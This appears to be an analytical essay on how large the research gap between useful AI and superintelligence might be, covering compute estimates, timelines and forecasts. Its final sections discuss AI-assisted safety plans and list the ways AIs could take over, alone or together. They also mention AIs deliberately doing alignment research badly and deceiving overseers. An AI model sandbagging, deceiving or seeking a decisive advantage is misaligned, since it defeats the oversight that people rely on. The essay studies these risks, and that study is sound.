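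Byrnes agreed that comparing 30 hours of driving lessons with a self-driving car's training data is unfair. His point was that no existing algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. He thinks companies would have used such an algorithm if it existed, because it would have been much easier than what they did. The post's author replied that an AI like that might be too big for a car's computer, and gave a 60% chance that a much larger EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. But this wouldn't meet Byrnes's challenge, because the system would be learning from practice at driving rather than applying general experience to a new task.

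Byrnes also has a good answer to the estimate of visual information. By his recollection, more than 99% of the brain's sensory data comes through the eyes, yet people born blind are as capable as anyone else except where sight matters. Deafblind people receive even less data. The amount of raw data therefore can't explain much of human intelligence. He also objects to leaving imagined practice out of the count. Even if AlphaZero could have learned the rules from 100 real games and simulated the other 40 million internally, he would still consider those 40 million important for understanding how it learns.

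The post makes a strong case that the famous ratios are not evidence of one great missing idea. Byrnes makes a strong case that something is missing even when the comparison is fair, and the post agrees that a few algorithmic ideas are missing, though not very exotic ones. Their disagreement matters for the research gap because it affects how gradual progress would be. If developers need to combine several known parts, they will probably add them one at a time, and each addition could make the AI more useful before the last part is in place. If the parts work only after someone finds a new way to combine them, progress could still be sudden.

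### What the historical comparisons can establish

Evidence from other software favours gradual progress. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, report a 2013 study by Katja Grace that examined chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving, in some cases over several decades. Improvements tended to be incremental and formed fairly smooth curves "on the scale of years". This is reasonable evidence about fields where people compete on an established problem, but it is less relevant to the arrival of a new method. A curve that looks smooth over 20 years could also include a takeoff that felt abrupt to people at the time.

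Byrnes's main examples on the other side are nuclear chain reactions and causal inference. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he responds to the objection that physicists couldn't have produced a chain reaction much earlier. He says that AI researchers may similarly lack some piece of understanding. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that a much better kind of AI would already exist if it were possible. But the example is weak evidence about how much work follows the missing insight. The chain reaction in a bomb takes a fraction of a second, but it took years of effort to bring about. Physicists identified fission around the end of 1938, the first reactor ran in December 1942, and the first bomb exploded in 1945, after a project that employed more than 100,000 people, most of them in construction and production rather than research.

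Pearl and others spent years developing their framework for causal inference, so that example doesn't show that the work after an insight is quick either. Bitcoin is a better precedent for a small gap, since its inventor published the idea in October 2008 and released working software about two months later. But Bitcoin only has to follow a short list of rules, whereas a superintelligence has to succeed in almost every field.

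A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* made the opposing comparison, noting that several other kinds of network, including RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, perform about as well as transformers but not much better. The commenter concluded that they all share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Another commenter replied that the bottleneck might lie in the whole approach these networks share. This reply is sound because developers train them all in much the same way, to predict human text. The alternatives also aren't fully independent attempts. *The End of Transformers?* (2025), a survey of such designs, found them hard to classify because their ideas and mechanisms overlap.

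The parity suggests that the transformer was less special than it appears in Gundlach and colleagues' table. xLSTM descends from the LSTM, which the transformer beat by an estimated factor of 352. If an improved LSTM can match transformers, more than one design can provide most of that gain. This fits Byrnes's suggestion that different lines of research could arrive at brain-like AGI. It also fits Christiano's view that many teams would get there at about the same time, each after building a slightly worse version.

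## How much computing a human-level learner needs

Christiano expects many teams to each build a slightly worse version first, but whether they can depends partly on how much an attempt costs. If training an AI to human level takes a few chips and a few weeks, a small team can try dozens of designs at full scale without waiting for investors or a new data centre. If it takes a huge data centre, only the largest companies can try. They would then build the first versions while the method is still poor, and the research gap would include making the method cheaper.

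No human-level AI exists yet, so both sides start from the human brain to estimate how much computation training one would take. A person becomes a competent adult after 20 or 30 years of learning. The estimate therefore depends on how much computation the brain does each second, and on whether an AI could learn as much as a person does from one lifetime's worth of that computation.

### Carlsmith's estimate for the brain

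Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), his report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He considered four methods of estimating the computing power needed.

He gives most weight to counting the signals between brain cells. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and he thinks an average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, that comes to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. He thinks this probably covers learning as well, but he is less sure of that.

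Another method scales up from a part of the brain that computers can already imitate. Estimates for the retina run from 10^9 calculations a second for detecting edges and motion to 10^14 for neural networks that predict the retina's output. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times larger, depending on the measure, so the results range from 10^12 to 10^20. A third method uses the minimum energy that physics requires to erase one bit of information, which limits a brain running on 20 watts to erasing at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. The last method uses the amount of information the brain's parts send one another, but Carlsmith discusses it only briefly and hasn't vetted the figures.

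He concludes that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10^21. In a shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), he explains "enough" by comparing the brain to an old bridge. Counting the bridge's bricks tells you how many are sufficient for a bridge, but a better design might use far fewer.

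Carlsmith assumes that the computer has all the memory and bandwidth it needs. He doesn't estimate how hard it would be to find the right software, or how much computation it would take to train it. Leaving out training matters because it can take far more computation than running the trained software. One image-recognition network he mentions uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture, but training it took about 10^19, a billion times as much.

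### Byrnes's gaming computer

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, starts from Carlsmith's count of signals but prefers the low estimates of synapses and firing rates, and thinks one FLOP per signal is plenty. He treats 10^14 FLOP per second as a very conservative upper bound. An Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics chip (GPU) for gaming computers, can do about that much. He gives a 75% chance that one such gaming computer could run an AGI as good at science as John von Neumann, at human speed.

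Byrnes expects the true figure to be lower because simulating a machine's parts takes much more computation than doing the machine's job. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can do so much more slowly by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. Byrnes also cites the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer struggled to make a perfect software copy of it run on a 3-gigahertz PC, but in the 1990s people played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs using less faithful copies. Byrnes lowers his estimate by "maybe a factor of 100" for this and says he isn't justifying the number. The principle is sound, but nobody can know how large the saving is without knowing the algorithm.

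Most of the post is about running an AGI rather than training one. On training, Byrnes observes that raising a newborn to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as a year of the engineer's work. He cites Holden Karnofsky's estimate, extrapolated from LLMs, that the same ratio for AI would be several hundred million. With a ratio of 300 million, an AGI that ran at 10^14 FLOP per second would take about 10^30 FLOP to train, or 50,000 times as much as GPT-4. Byrnes had no great explanation for the difference and told a commenter that he was "confused" about training. By 2025, in *Foom & Doom 1*, he guessed that one gaming GPU would be enough to train an AGI from scratch as well as to run it.

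The brain is a reasonable guide because it is the only known learner with these abilities, and it has the lower ratio. But the training estimate depends on one more assumption than the running estimate, so it deserves less confidence than his 75%.

### Comparing the totals

GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to need a thousandth of that. The table compares this with other totals. Its figures are based on an H100 that can do 10^15 FLOP per second and runs at 40% utilization, which is typical of large training runs. The costs are scaled from Greenblatt's rough figure of $200,000 for a human lifetime in 2025.

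| Basis of the estimate | Total FLOP | Time on ten H100s | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes: a thousandth of GPT-4 | 2 × 10^22 | 2 months | $13,000 |
| 30 years at Byrnes's upper bound for running | 10^23 | 10 months | $70,000 |
| Greenblatt's human lifetime | 3 × 10^23 | 2.4 years | $200,000 |
| 30 years at Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP per second | 10^24 | 8 years | $700,000 |
| Greenblatt's early version: 1,000 lifetimes | 3 × 10^26 | 2,400 years | $200 million |

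Byrnes expects a training run to take a couple of weeks on hardware like ten H100s. By this arithmetic it would take 58 days, or 23 at full utilization. Finishing in two weeks would take about 40 H100s, which a small company could easily rent. He also says that a single gaming GPU might need "many months". An RTX 4090 would need nearly eight years at its standard speed, or nine months at lower precision, where it runs about ten times as fast. The inconsistency in his figures is small for guesses of this kind.

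The differences between the rows matter more. A team with $2 million for computing could afford about 150 training runs at Byrnes's figure, or ten at Greenblatt's figure for one lifetime. If training took 1,000 lifetimes of computing, the same money would pay for a hundredth of a run. A well-funded start-up could afford any of the top four rows, so even at Carlsmith's central estimate, a small team could train a human-level AI if it had an algorithm as efficient as the brain's.

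### Memory and connections

In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, the engineer Jacob Cannell argues that counting arithmetic operations makes GPUs look better suited to running a human-level learner than they are. In the brain, each synapse both stores information and computes with it, while a GPU has to fetch information from separate memory. By his figures, a high-end chip can do about 10^15 operations a second but only about 10^12 fetches. LLM developers get around this by using each number they fetch many times, for example by applying it to many words at once.

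Suppose a brain-like AI needs a separate memory fetch for each of 10^14 synaptic signals a second, or 10^23 fetches over 32 years. Ten GPUs making 10^12 fetches a second each would take more than 300 years, compared with two months in the first row of the table. Cannell estimates that training a human-level AI on GPUs would take 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, depending mainly on how much memory bandwidth matters. In his comments on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he adds that most possible connections between neurons don't exist. A GPU works best on full grids of numbers, so most of its operations would be multiplications by zero, and running a brain model that way would take about 10^17 FLOP per second.

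Byrnes's main reply is that the brain stores far less information than its number of synapses suggests. He compared people's knowledge with that of LLMs and estimated that an adult brain holds at most about 10 gigabytes. An RTX 4090 graphics card could read all of it 100 times a second. In 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a commenter reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. He says this hardly affects his conclusion, but the card has only 24 gigabytes of memory, so a mind near the new limit wouldn't fit on it.

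Cannell answered that compact storage takes more computation to use. A program that packs a scene into a small network has to run the whole network to work out a single point, whereas a large look-up table gives the answer quickly. If the brain uses so many synapses to save computation, a compressed version would need more computation than the brain does. Byrnes estimated that one forward and backward pass through GPT-3 takes about a tenth as many operations as the brain's language areas use to think a thought, so the brain's extra storage doesn't seem to save it any computation. Cannell estimated that the two use roughly the same number of operations, but he pointed out that the brain learns language from perhaps a hundredth as much text, or less.

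That last point is the strongest part of Cannell's case, because it concerns learning. Byrnes has since accepted that a learner needs more capacity than it ends up using, because it must keep track of many ideas that will probably turn out to be wrong. He guesses that this matters for less than 1% of the brain's signals. If he is wrong, memory could be a much bigger problem in training than in running the finished AI.

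Parallel training, an existing technique, could also get around the problem. If a brain-like AI can learn from 1,000 streams of experience at once, each fetch serves all 1,000, and the 300 years shrink to about four months. Byrnes expects training to run in parallel. It may not work as well for an AI that builds each new idea on the last, since 1,000 beginners who each study for a week don't learn as much as one person who studies for 20 years.

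A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* made a similar objection about the brain's connections, which link distant neurons in very few steps. Matching the rate at which signals travel along them would take 5,000 modern GPUs, according to the commenter, who got the figure from OpenAI's o3 model and hadn't checked it. That implies about 10^15 signals a second, the top of Carlsmith's range. The bottom of his range would take 50 GPUs, which is still too many for a gaming computer but not for a start-up.

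### Is the brain already close to the best design?

Cannell also doubts that anyone will suddenly find software that is many orders of magnitude more efficient. He thinks the brain is near a Pareto frontier, meaning no design can do better in one respect without doing worse in another. Evolution has experimented with neural circuits for half a billion years and arrived at similar solutions in separate lineages, and AI researchers have since rediscovered them. He points out that even AlphaZero, which used 5,000 of Google's AI chips, played far more games of Go than any human expert could in a lifetime, so it didn't learn more from each game than people do.

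Cannell's argument works better against Yudkowsky than against Byrnes. Yudkowsky has said he wouldn't be surprised if human ingenuity could eventually fit AGI on a home computer from 1995. Byrnes only needs software that roughly matches the brain, and Cannell's own figure for a lifetime of the brain's synaptic signals, about 10^23, is close to Byrnes's upper bound. They disagree about how well a GPU can do the brain's work. Much of Cannell's evidence also concerns energy, which Byrnes thinks hardly matters. A computer that used 1,000 times as much power as the brain would cost about $2 an hour in electricity.

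### Evolution as hidden training

Evolution produced the newborn's brain through a very long search, and an AI that starts without the results of that search may need more than one lifetime of learning. If developers had to repeat a million lifetimes of the search, they would need 3 × 10^29 FLOP, which would cost $200 billion at Greenblatt's price. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* asked him why he used one human lifetime rather than something closer to evolutionary time. Greenblatt said he puts some weight on both but less on evolution, because it seems "insanely inefficient". The commenter replied that evolution also had far more data to work with.

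Byrnes accepts that evolution fine-tuned some of the brain's settings, such as how its regions connect and how fast they learn. He thinks a small team could get these settings right with some trial and error. Another commenter estimated that the part of the genome that codes for the brain is about one megabyte. That small size supports Byrnes's view less than it seems to, because a small amount of information can still be hard to find, just as a short password can take a very long time to guess. But developers can also study a finished brain, which evolution couldn't do.

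The trial and error would count as research, and its cost would depend on the price of a training run. A thousand full runs would cost about $13 million using Byrnes's figure and $200 million using Greenblatt's lifetime figure. Even if it takes many attempts to find the settings that evolution found, cheap training would keep the research gap fairly small, because a few people could set up the attempts and let computers run them.

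### Greenblatt's thousandfold bottleneck

Greenblatt's proposed bottleneck, that the first version will need 1,000 times the computation of a human lifetime, is compatible with almost everything Byrnes wrote in 2023. Byrnes's 75% applies to about three years after people widely know how to build such an AGI, which allows time to reduce the computation it needs. Three years would be just enough to remove the factor of 1,000 if efficiency improved tenfold each year, but not if it only tripled each year.

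Byrnes himself describes something like Greenblatt's scenario. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he lists the ways he might be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more. The first is that researchers will miss a principle the brain uses to save computation, make up for it with more chips, and still not have found it several years later.

His case for a sudden takeoff therefore requires the efficiency work to come early, while the method still looks irrelevant. He expects this because nobody would put up with slow training runs for long. He also argues that people run far more experiments on small computers than on giant ones, so a start-up or university group might well find the new method and bring it to human level on the machines it already has.

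Both reasons are plausible for a method that shows promise on small machines. They are weaker if the missing principle is hard to find, because then a few months of engineering won't remove the handicap, and whoever can run 1,000 lifetimes of computation will reach human level first. Greenblatt's scenario still needs a company that will bet on a method before it beats LLMs. But $200 million, which was a lot for an unproven idea when GPT-4 was new, is a tiny fraction of what the largest technology companies spend on data centres in 2026.

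### What would change the estimate

Findings in neuroscience could raise or lower the estimate. Carlsmith mentions neural-network models of single neurons that are so detailed that simulating the whole brain with them would take about 10^21 FLOP per second. If experiments showed that people's abilities depend on that much detail, or on very precise timing, gaming GPUs would be far too slow. Evidence that the brain uses many neurons to do one simple job would lower the estimate. Byrnes suspects that this is true of the cortex's minicolumns, which are groups of about 100 closely connected neurons, and that a programmer might be able to replace each minicolumn with a single function.

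Better measurements of how much people remember would help settle the argument about memory. Falling training costs for LLMs would be less informative, because Byrnes expects the new method's performance to depend on computing power in a different way.

The best evidence would come from an early prototype, even a weak one. Its developers could measure how much computation it needs to learn something that children or animals learn, how much of the time its chips are idle while data arrives from memory, and whether it learns as well from 1,000 parallel streams as from one long one. If the prototype learned with about as little computation as an animal, Greenblatt's bottleneck would probably be gone before the method produced impressive results. If it needed hundreds of GPUs to learn what a rat learns, large companies would probably have the first human-level versions.

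## What the size of the gap implies for timelines

Cheap computing lets more people try to build a human-level learner, but it doesn't determine when one of them will succeed. The research gap affects only the takeoff, which Byrnes expects to last 0 to 2 years. He expects ASI "probably" 5 to 25 years from June 2025, or between 2030 and 2050. Nearly all of that wait comes before the takeoff starts. If the takeoff lasted six years instead of two, ASI would arrive four years later, a small change compared with the twenty-year range of his forecast.

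### Byrnes's reasons for his dates

Byrnes offers the range in *Foom & Doom 1* with little confidence, but he defends both ends of it. To those who think 2030 is too soon, he points out that LLMs did not exist in 2018 and that GPT-4 came out in 2023. During those five years, companies also had to build huge data centres and train a large pool of engineers, and a new method wouldn't have to wait for either. Deep learning was a backwater as recently as 2012. He disagrees with people who think the brain is too complicated to copy within 25 years, but he grants that it could take longer.

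His only response to people who expect ASI before 2030 is his own sense of where researchers are and how fast they have been moving. He also thinks nobody can rule out ASI taking until 2050, because people sometimes miss simple ideas for decades.

The history of LLMs is better evidence of how fast a method develops than of when someone will discover one, because the transformer already existed when those five years began. Byrnes doesn't seem to have revised the range. In December 2025, he restated his general view in *My AGI safety research*, writing that "someone someday" will work out the brain's learning algorithm or reinvent something similar. He added a note to *Foom & Doom 1* in July 2026 but didn't change the dates.

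### Two worlds that reach ASI in 2040

Two hypothetical worlds both reach ASI at the start of 2040, through a method nobody has found in 2026. The method first impresses people in the middle of 2038 in the short-gap world and at the start of 2030 in the long-gap world.

An observer in the long-gap world at the start of 2037 has seven years of results to study. Companies sell products that use the method, and researchers publish its test scores. If the scores have risen steadily from 0 in 2030 to 70, on a scale where 100 is ASI, a straight line through them reaches 100 in 2040. Real progress would be less regular, but the observer would at least know which method to watch.

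An observer in the short-gap world sees LLMs that are much better and cheaper than those of 2026. A few toy demonstrations of the method that will lead to ASI are somewhere among thousands of papers on other methods. The observer can measure LLM progress very precisely and still learn almost nothing about ASI.

The size of the gap also affects what people can conclude from the absence of impressive new kinds of AI. If none has appeared by 2037 and takeoff lasts ten years, a new method can't produce ASI before 2047, but if takeoff lasts less than two years, it could do so in 2038. The same reasoning applies in October 2026, when the strongest general systems are all LLMs. Someone who believes in a ten-year takeoff can be confident that no new method will produce ASI before late 2036, while Byrnes can't be confident of any such delay. A short gap removes one reason to think ASI must be far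 off, but it doesn't make an early date likely.

### If LLMs stall

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argued that if LLMs stop short of AGI, very short timelines lose their only support. Neuroscience is an old field but hasn't found the brain's core algorithm, if there is one. Even if LLMs showed some intelligence before stalling, that wouldn't prove researchers were one insight away from AGI. The commenter therefore saw no compelling reason to expect a much better method within 5 or 10 years.

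Greenblatt replied that there is a reason that doesn't depend on the success of LLMs. People can now cheaply do training runs that use as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime. He expected the price, about $200,000 in 2025, to fall to about $30,000 within five years.

His argument draws on the "lifetime anchor" from a 2020 report on biological anchors by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. An anchor is a biological quantity used to estimate the unknown amount of computation needed to train an AI. The lifetime anchor assumes that this is roughly the amount a human brain performs while growing up. Other estimates start from the far larger amount that evolution used. As the AI Futures Project explains, Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a human brain, and then when AI developers would have that much, allowing for better algorithms. Her median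 date for AGI was 2050.

At the rate Greenblatt assumes, the price of computing halves about every 22 months. A training run of 1,000 lifetimes, his example of an inefficient early version, would cost $200 million in 2025, $30 million in 2030 and $4.5 million in 2035. So if the lifetime anchor is roughly right, many teams will be able to afford full-scale attempts within the decade. He therefore says most of the anchor's probability falls in those ten years.

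But computation is not enough by itself. By Greenblatt's figures, GPT-4's training used about 67 human lifetimes' worth of computation, and the result was not AGI. More people can now afford to try, which makes a discovery more likely, though nobody knows by how much.

Greenblatt didn't think such reasons alone justified more than about a 25% chance of AGI within ten years. If LLM progress fizzled, he put the chance at about 20% over the next decade, depending on how it fizzled. He noted that a new method could build on LLMs even if they weren't enough by themselves. The commenter, who worried that people expect AGI within a decade mostly out of habit, decided that the two might not disagree. If the chance stayed the same every year, 20% per decade would mean a 50% chance after 31 years.

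Greenblatt's figure is close to what Byrnes's range implies. If Byrnes spread his probability evenly between 5 and 25 years from now, a quarter of it would fall within the next ten years, or somewhat less if he allowed for a wait of more than 25 years. The two disagree sharply about the research gap but give similar odds for the decade, because those odds depend mostly on when somebody has the idea.

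### Opinions on the interval itself

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked not only when human-level AI will arrive, as most surveys do, but also how long superintelligence would take after that. They invited about 550 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 answered. They defined human-level AI as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and superintelligence as one that greatly surpasses every human in most professions. The table gives the median probability that respondents assigned to reaching superintelligence within the stated time after human-level AI.

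| Respondents | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on AGI | 15% | 90% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 5% | 50% |
| All | 10% | 75% |

People from the AGI conferences gave 72 of the 170 answers, which raised the overall figures. The respondents also had no particular method in mind. When asked what would contribute most to human-level AI, 42% chose algorithms from neuroscience, 40% chose neural networks and 33% chose methods that were still completely unknown. The survey therefore records what people thought about AI in general before LLMs, and provides little information about any one route.

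Later surveys have not produced a consensus on dates either. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date for AGI was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. Answers also changed a great deal when the survey asked for a year instead of a probability.

Some forecasters now expect the crossing to be much faster. In December 2025, Eli Lifland gave a 30% chance that ASI follows within a year of the automated coder and a 60% chance that it follows within three. His model gave 26% and 43%, but he raised both, partly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip research, chip production and the wider economy. On the LLM route, an automated coder probably comes before an AI that can do most professions, so Lifland expects AI to cover a longer distance in far less time than most of Müller and Bostrom's respondents did.

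In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project made progress in its model somewhat slower, because companies have to train a new AI before they can benefit from better software. Brendan Halstead, who forecasts with Kokotajlo and Lifland, added a 25% chance that, because of unforeseen steps, it will take at least six months to get from the automated coder to an AI that matches top experts.

### Arrival forecasts in 2026

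Forecasts of when AGI will arrive use very different definitions. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when an automated coder will arrive, while METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) forecasts the automation of AI research as a whole. Metaculus, a forecasting website, asks about two kinds of general AI.

| Forecast | What AI must do | Date |
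|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April | Code so well that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Median mid-2028 |
| Lifland, April | The same | Median mid-2030 |
| Halstead, August | The same | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| METR, February | 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| Metaculus, July, "weakly general AI" | Pass a Turing test and a school mathematics exam, and learn an old video game | August 2028 |
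| Metaculus, July, "first general AI system" | Pass a harder Turing test and direct a robot to assemble a model car, among other tasks | October 2032 |

The AI Futures Project says its August forecasts were only slightly shorter than before. It also now assumes that AI companies go as fast as technically feasible, so a government-imposed slowdown would make the dates later.

The project also forecasts when an AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* read its charts as showing about a 50% chance of this by July 2029. The commenter asked whether that meant even odds of an AI that could design and program a winning robot for a university competition, and was told it did.

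The table shows no link between a smaller gap and an earlier date. Kokotajlo expects a vast amount of research and gives one of the earliest dates, while Byrnes expects almost none and allows for 2050.

### Why LLM trends say little about a new method

The AI Futures Project now estimates the date of the automated coder in three ways, using the length of tasks AI can complete, the revenue of AI companies, and how much AI speeds up programmers. Its simple version of the last method assumes that the speed-up, minus one, doubles at regular intervals. If the present speed-up is u, the required one is U, and the doubling time is d, the wait is

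T = d × log₂[(U − 1)/(u − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median guesses are a twofold speed-up today, a 20-fold speed-up for the automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. On these guesses, the automated coder arrives in 21 months, or about May 2028. If AI currently speeds up programmers by only 4%, which he considers roughly the lower bound, it arrives in 44 months, in 2030.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave similar dates. Their agreement is some evidence about LLMs, though the forecasters chose many of the inputs by judgement. METR warns that in the method based on task length, the forecast arrival of the automated coder can move from 2028 to 2049 depending on one uncertain parameter, which determines whether each doubling of task length gets easier than the last. Since all three methods measure LLMs, their agreement is almost no evidence about when someone will discover a different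 learning algorithm.

Forecasts also change quickly with news about LLMs. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how experts were sceptical of short timelines in 2025, then many suddenly predicted an imminent intelligence explosion in early 2026. Byrnes had little reason to change his dates either way. LLM progress would affect them mainly if LLMs speed up the search for the new method, or if any replacement will continue the LLM trend from where it stopped, as Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*.

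### The problem of testing the view

Byrnes's view is hard to test because it doesn't depend on current evidence. In their 2023 exchange, Christiano told him that people could always say each new achievement wasn't real thinking, and that someone shameless enough could keep saying so until the very end. If no impressive new method had appeared by 2030, or even by 2045, that would still fit Byrnes's view.

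The objection is mostly right about the dates. Even if ASI hadn't arrived by 2050, Byrnes could point out that he only said "probably". But his claim about the research gap would be wrong if a new method did important things that LLMs can't, and its developers then spent hundreds of person-years on it without reaching ASI. If LLMs became superintelligent, he would be wrong about LLMs, but his claim about brain-like AGI would remain untested. Only the arrival of ASI would confirm that the gap is small, and by then it would be too late to prepare.

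Byrnes thinks people should do much the same things now whether AGI is 5 or 25 years away. People already plan that far ahead for climate change, infrastructure and retirement, and he thinks AGI in 25 years would still call for urgent planning.

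## What a short gap would mean for plans to make AI safe

Many researchers hope to use AI to make later AI safe. Their plan needs a period in which AI is capable enough to help but too weak to overpower people. If it takes thousands of person-years of research to get from useful AI to superintelligence, there will probably be such a period, though large numbers of AIs doing the research could make it short. If the gap is 0 to 30 person-years, there may be no such period.

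### Using AI to make AI safe

Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety* (2025), sets out the plan in general terms. He wants AI labour to strengthen three abilities:

- Safety progress, the ability to develop more capable AI safely. AIs would do much of the alignment research, which tries to give AI systems motives that people can trust. They could also secure the world's computers against hacking and develop defences against biological weapons.
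- Risk evaluation, the ability to tell how dangerous a new development is. AIs could design and run tests, and make forecasts.
- Capability restraint, the ability to slow or steer development when safety requires it. AIs could help to negotiate agreements and to design chips that show whether their owners are keeping to them.

Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, better AI speeds up the research that makes AI more capable. In the other, AI that people can safely use strengthens the three abilities, and these let people safely use the next, more capable AI. The second loop has to keep up with the first or slow it down. If AI does most of the capabilities research while people still have to do the safety research, he expects disaster, at least if alignment is hard and developers don't hold back.

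Carlsmith calls the useful period the "sweet spot", when AI could greatly improve all three abilities but people's precautions would still leave it no way to take over. He thinks developers should try to stay there as long as possible and have their AIs do as much safety work as they can. If developers can slow down only for a limited time, this seems the best time to do it, because each extra month brings more safety research than it would have earlier. He admits that a promise to race ahead and brake at the last moment invites scepticism.

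He doesn't claim that the sweet spot will exist. AI might become able to help only once it can also take over, or it might pass through the period too quickly to matter. People might also fail to get good work out of it, because they can't tell good alignment research from bad or because the AI deliberately does the research badly.

The length of the gap matters because the amount of safety research is roughly the workforce multiplied by the time available. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, the leading company's AIs do about 1.5 million person-years of work a year. If a fifth of that work went into safety, two months would produce 50,000 person-years. By Byrnes's upper bound on the compute needed to run a human-level AI, a small team with ten H100s could run about 100 copies at human speed, which would do about four person-years of work in two weeks. The team could rent more chips, but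 people would still have only two weeks to read the results and decide whether to trust them.

Carlsmith writes in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) that even an AI that could do alignment research well might not have enough time to do it. He says he has no fancy answer, and that people will have to make the time.

### Getting it right the first time

People often say that alignment is dangerous because humanity gets only one chance at it. In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), Carlsmith ties this claim to a decisive strategic advantage, a position from which AI could overpower everyone if it chose to. Once AI has that advantage, people's survival depends on its motives. He distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage.

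| Kind of advantage | How people would lose control | How to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI takes over without help from other AIs | Keep the rest of the world strong compared with any single AI |
| Coordination | Several AIs plan a takeover together | Keep AIs from coordinating, and rely less on AIs to guard other AIs |
| Short-term correlation | Many AIs seek power at about the same time, without a shared plan | Very hard, since keeping AIs from coordinating isn't enough |
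| Long-term correlation | Many AIs seek power over a longer period, without a shared plan | Notice and correct each case before the next |

Carlsmith wants to make sure no single AI ever has a unilateral advantage. He says this could be difficult if one AI can gain power very quickly or starts far ahead of the others, and a short research gap would make both more likely.

He also points out that people sometimes succeed at hard technical tasks on the first try. They landed on the Moon after practising in safer conditions that were similar enough to the real thing. With AI, developers can learn from failures that don't kill everyone, for example by catching an AI that is trying to take over. *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, a later post on the dispute, quotes other researchers who make similar points. One of them, Sam Marks, thinks AIs may try to deceive people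 before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to fix the problem.

Those chances depend on the speed of takeoff. Suppose developers need three months to find a fault, change the training and train the AI again. They get eight attempts if AI spends two years at the stage of clumsy deception, but none if a single training run takes it from clumsy to skilled within a week. They could still use what they had learned from LLMs, but only where the new AI resembled an LLM.

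### Byrnes's objections

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that Carlsmith's plan won't work for brain-like AGI. He thinks that by the time such an AI can do useful alignment research, it will also be able to invent ASI very easily, so there would be no "sweet spot" in Carlsmith's terms. He expects ASI to need only a little more iteration, while alignment will need difficult conceptual work and the ability to foresee new kinds of problems. Byrnes adds that an AI with bad motives would at best want to impress people, and that wrong ideas about alignment have often done that.

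However, a team with an AI that could invent ASI could keep it on other work, as long as the AI obeyed and no other team was close behind. Byrnes thinks a team with a long lead and excellent secrecy might gain some months this way. Those months could be very useful if the team had many chips and could judge the research. His objection also depends on the gap being small. If Greenblatt is right that the first version will be a thousand times less efficient than the brain, it might help with some kinds of research for years before anyone could turn it into ASI.

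Byrnes also sees a dilemma about publicity. If word gets out about how the new AI works, many more people will build it, and takeoff will be even faster. If the developers keep it secret, the public can't evaluate the risk and few researchers can work on making the AI safe. The developers could instead show the method to a few trusted outsiders who are bound to secrecy. A large company could arrange this fairly easily, but a university group or a start-up might not know whom to approach. Each new person would also make a leak more likely.

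His objection about testing is harder to answer. An AI that keeps learning might not understand something on the day of the test but work it out a month later. Developers could repeat the tests, measure how fast the AI learns, or regularly reset it to an earlier state. But repeated tests work only if the AI changes little between them, and resetting the AI erases what it has learned, which makes it much less useful for research. Brain-like AGI would share this problem with LLMs that learn while in use.

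Byrnes's objections concern help from the new kind of AI, and he supports getting help from LLMs where possible. By his own dates, LLMs may have until between 2030 and 2050 to provide it. If he is also right that they will never become superintelligent, this could be a long and relatively safe period for using AI to work on safety.

The evidence on whether LLMs can do research by themselves is mixed, so it is uncertain how much they could achieve in that time. They also can't run experiments on a method nobody has found. They therefore seem more likely to help secure software, which doesn't depend on the new method, than to help work out what would motivate a brain-like AGI.

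Even if LLMs themselves become superintelligent, it isn't clear that the plan will work. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told Reed (2026) that the leading companies' broadly similar plans could succeed, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. He also expects a "phase shift" as models surpass human intelligence, so lessons from weaker models might stop applying.

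### Would several smaller steps help?

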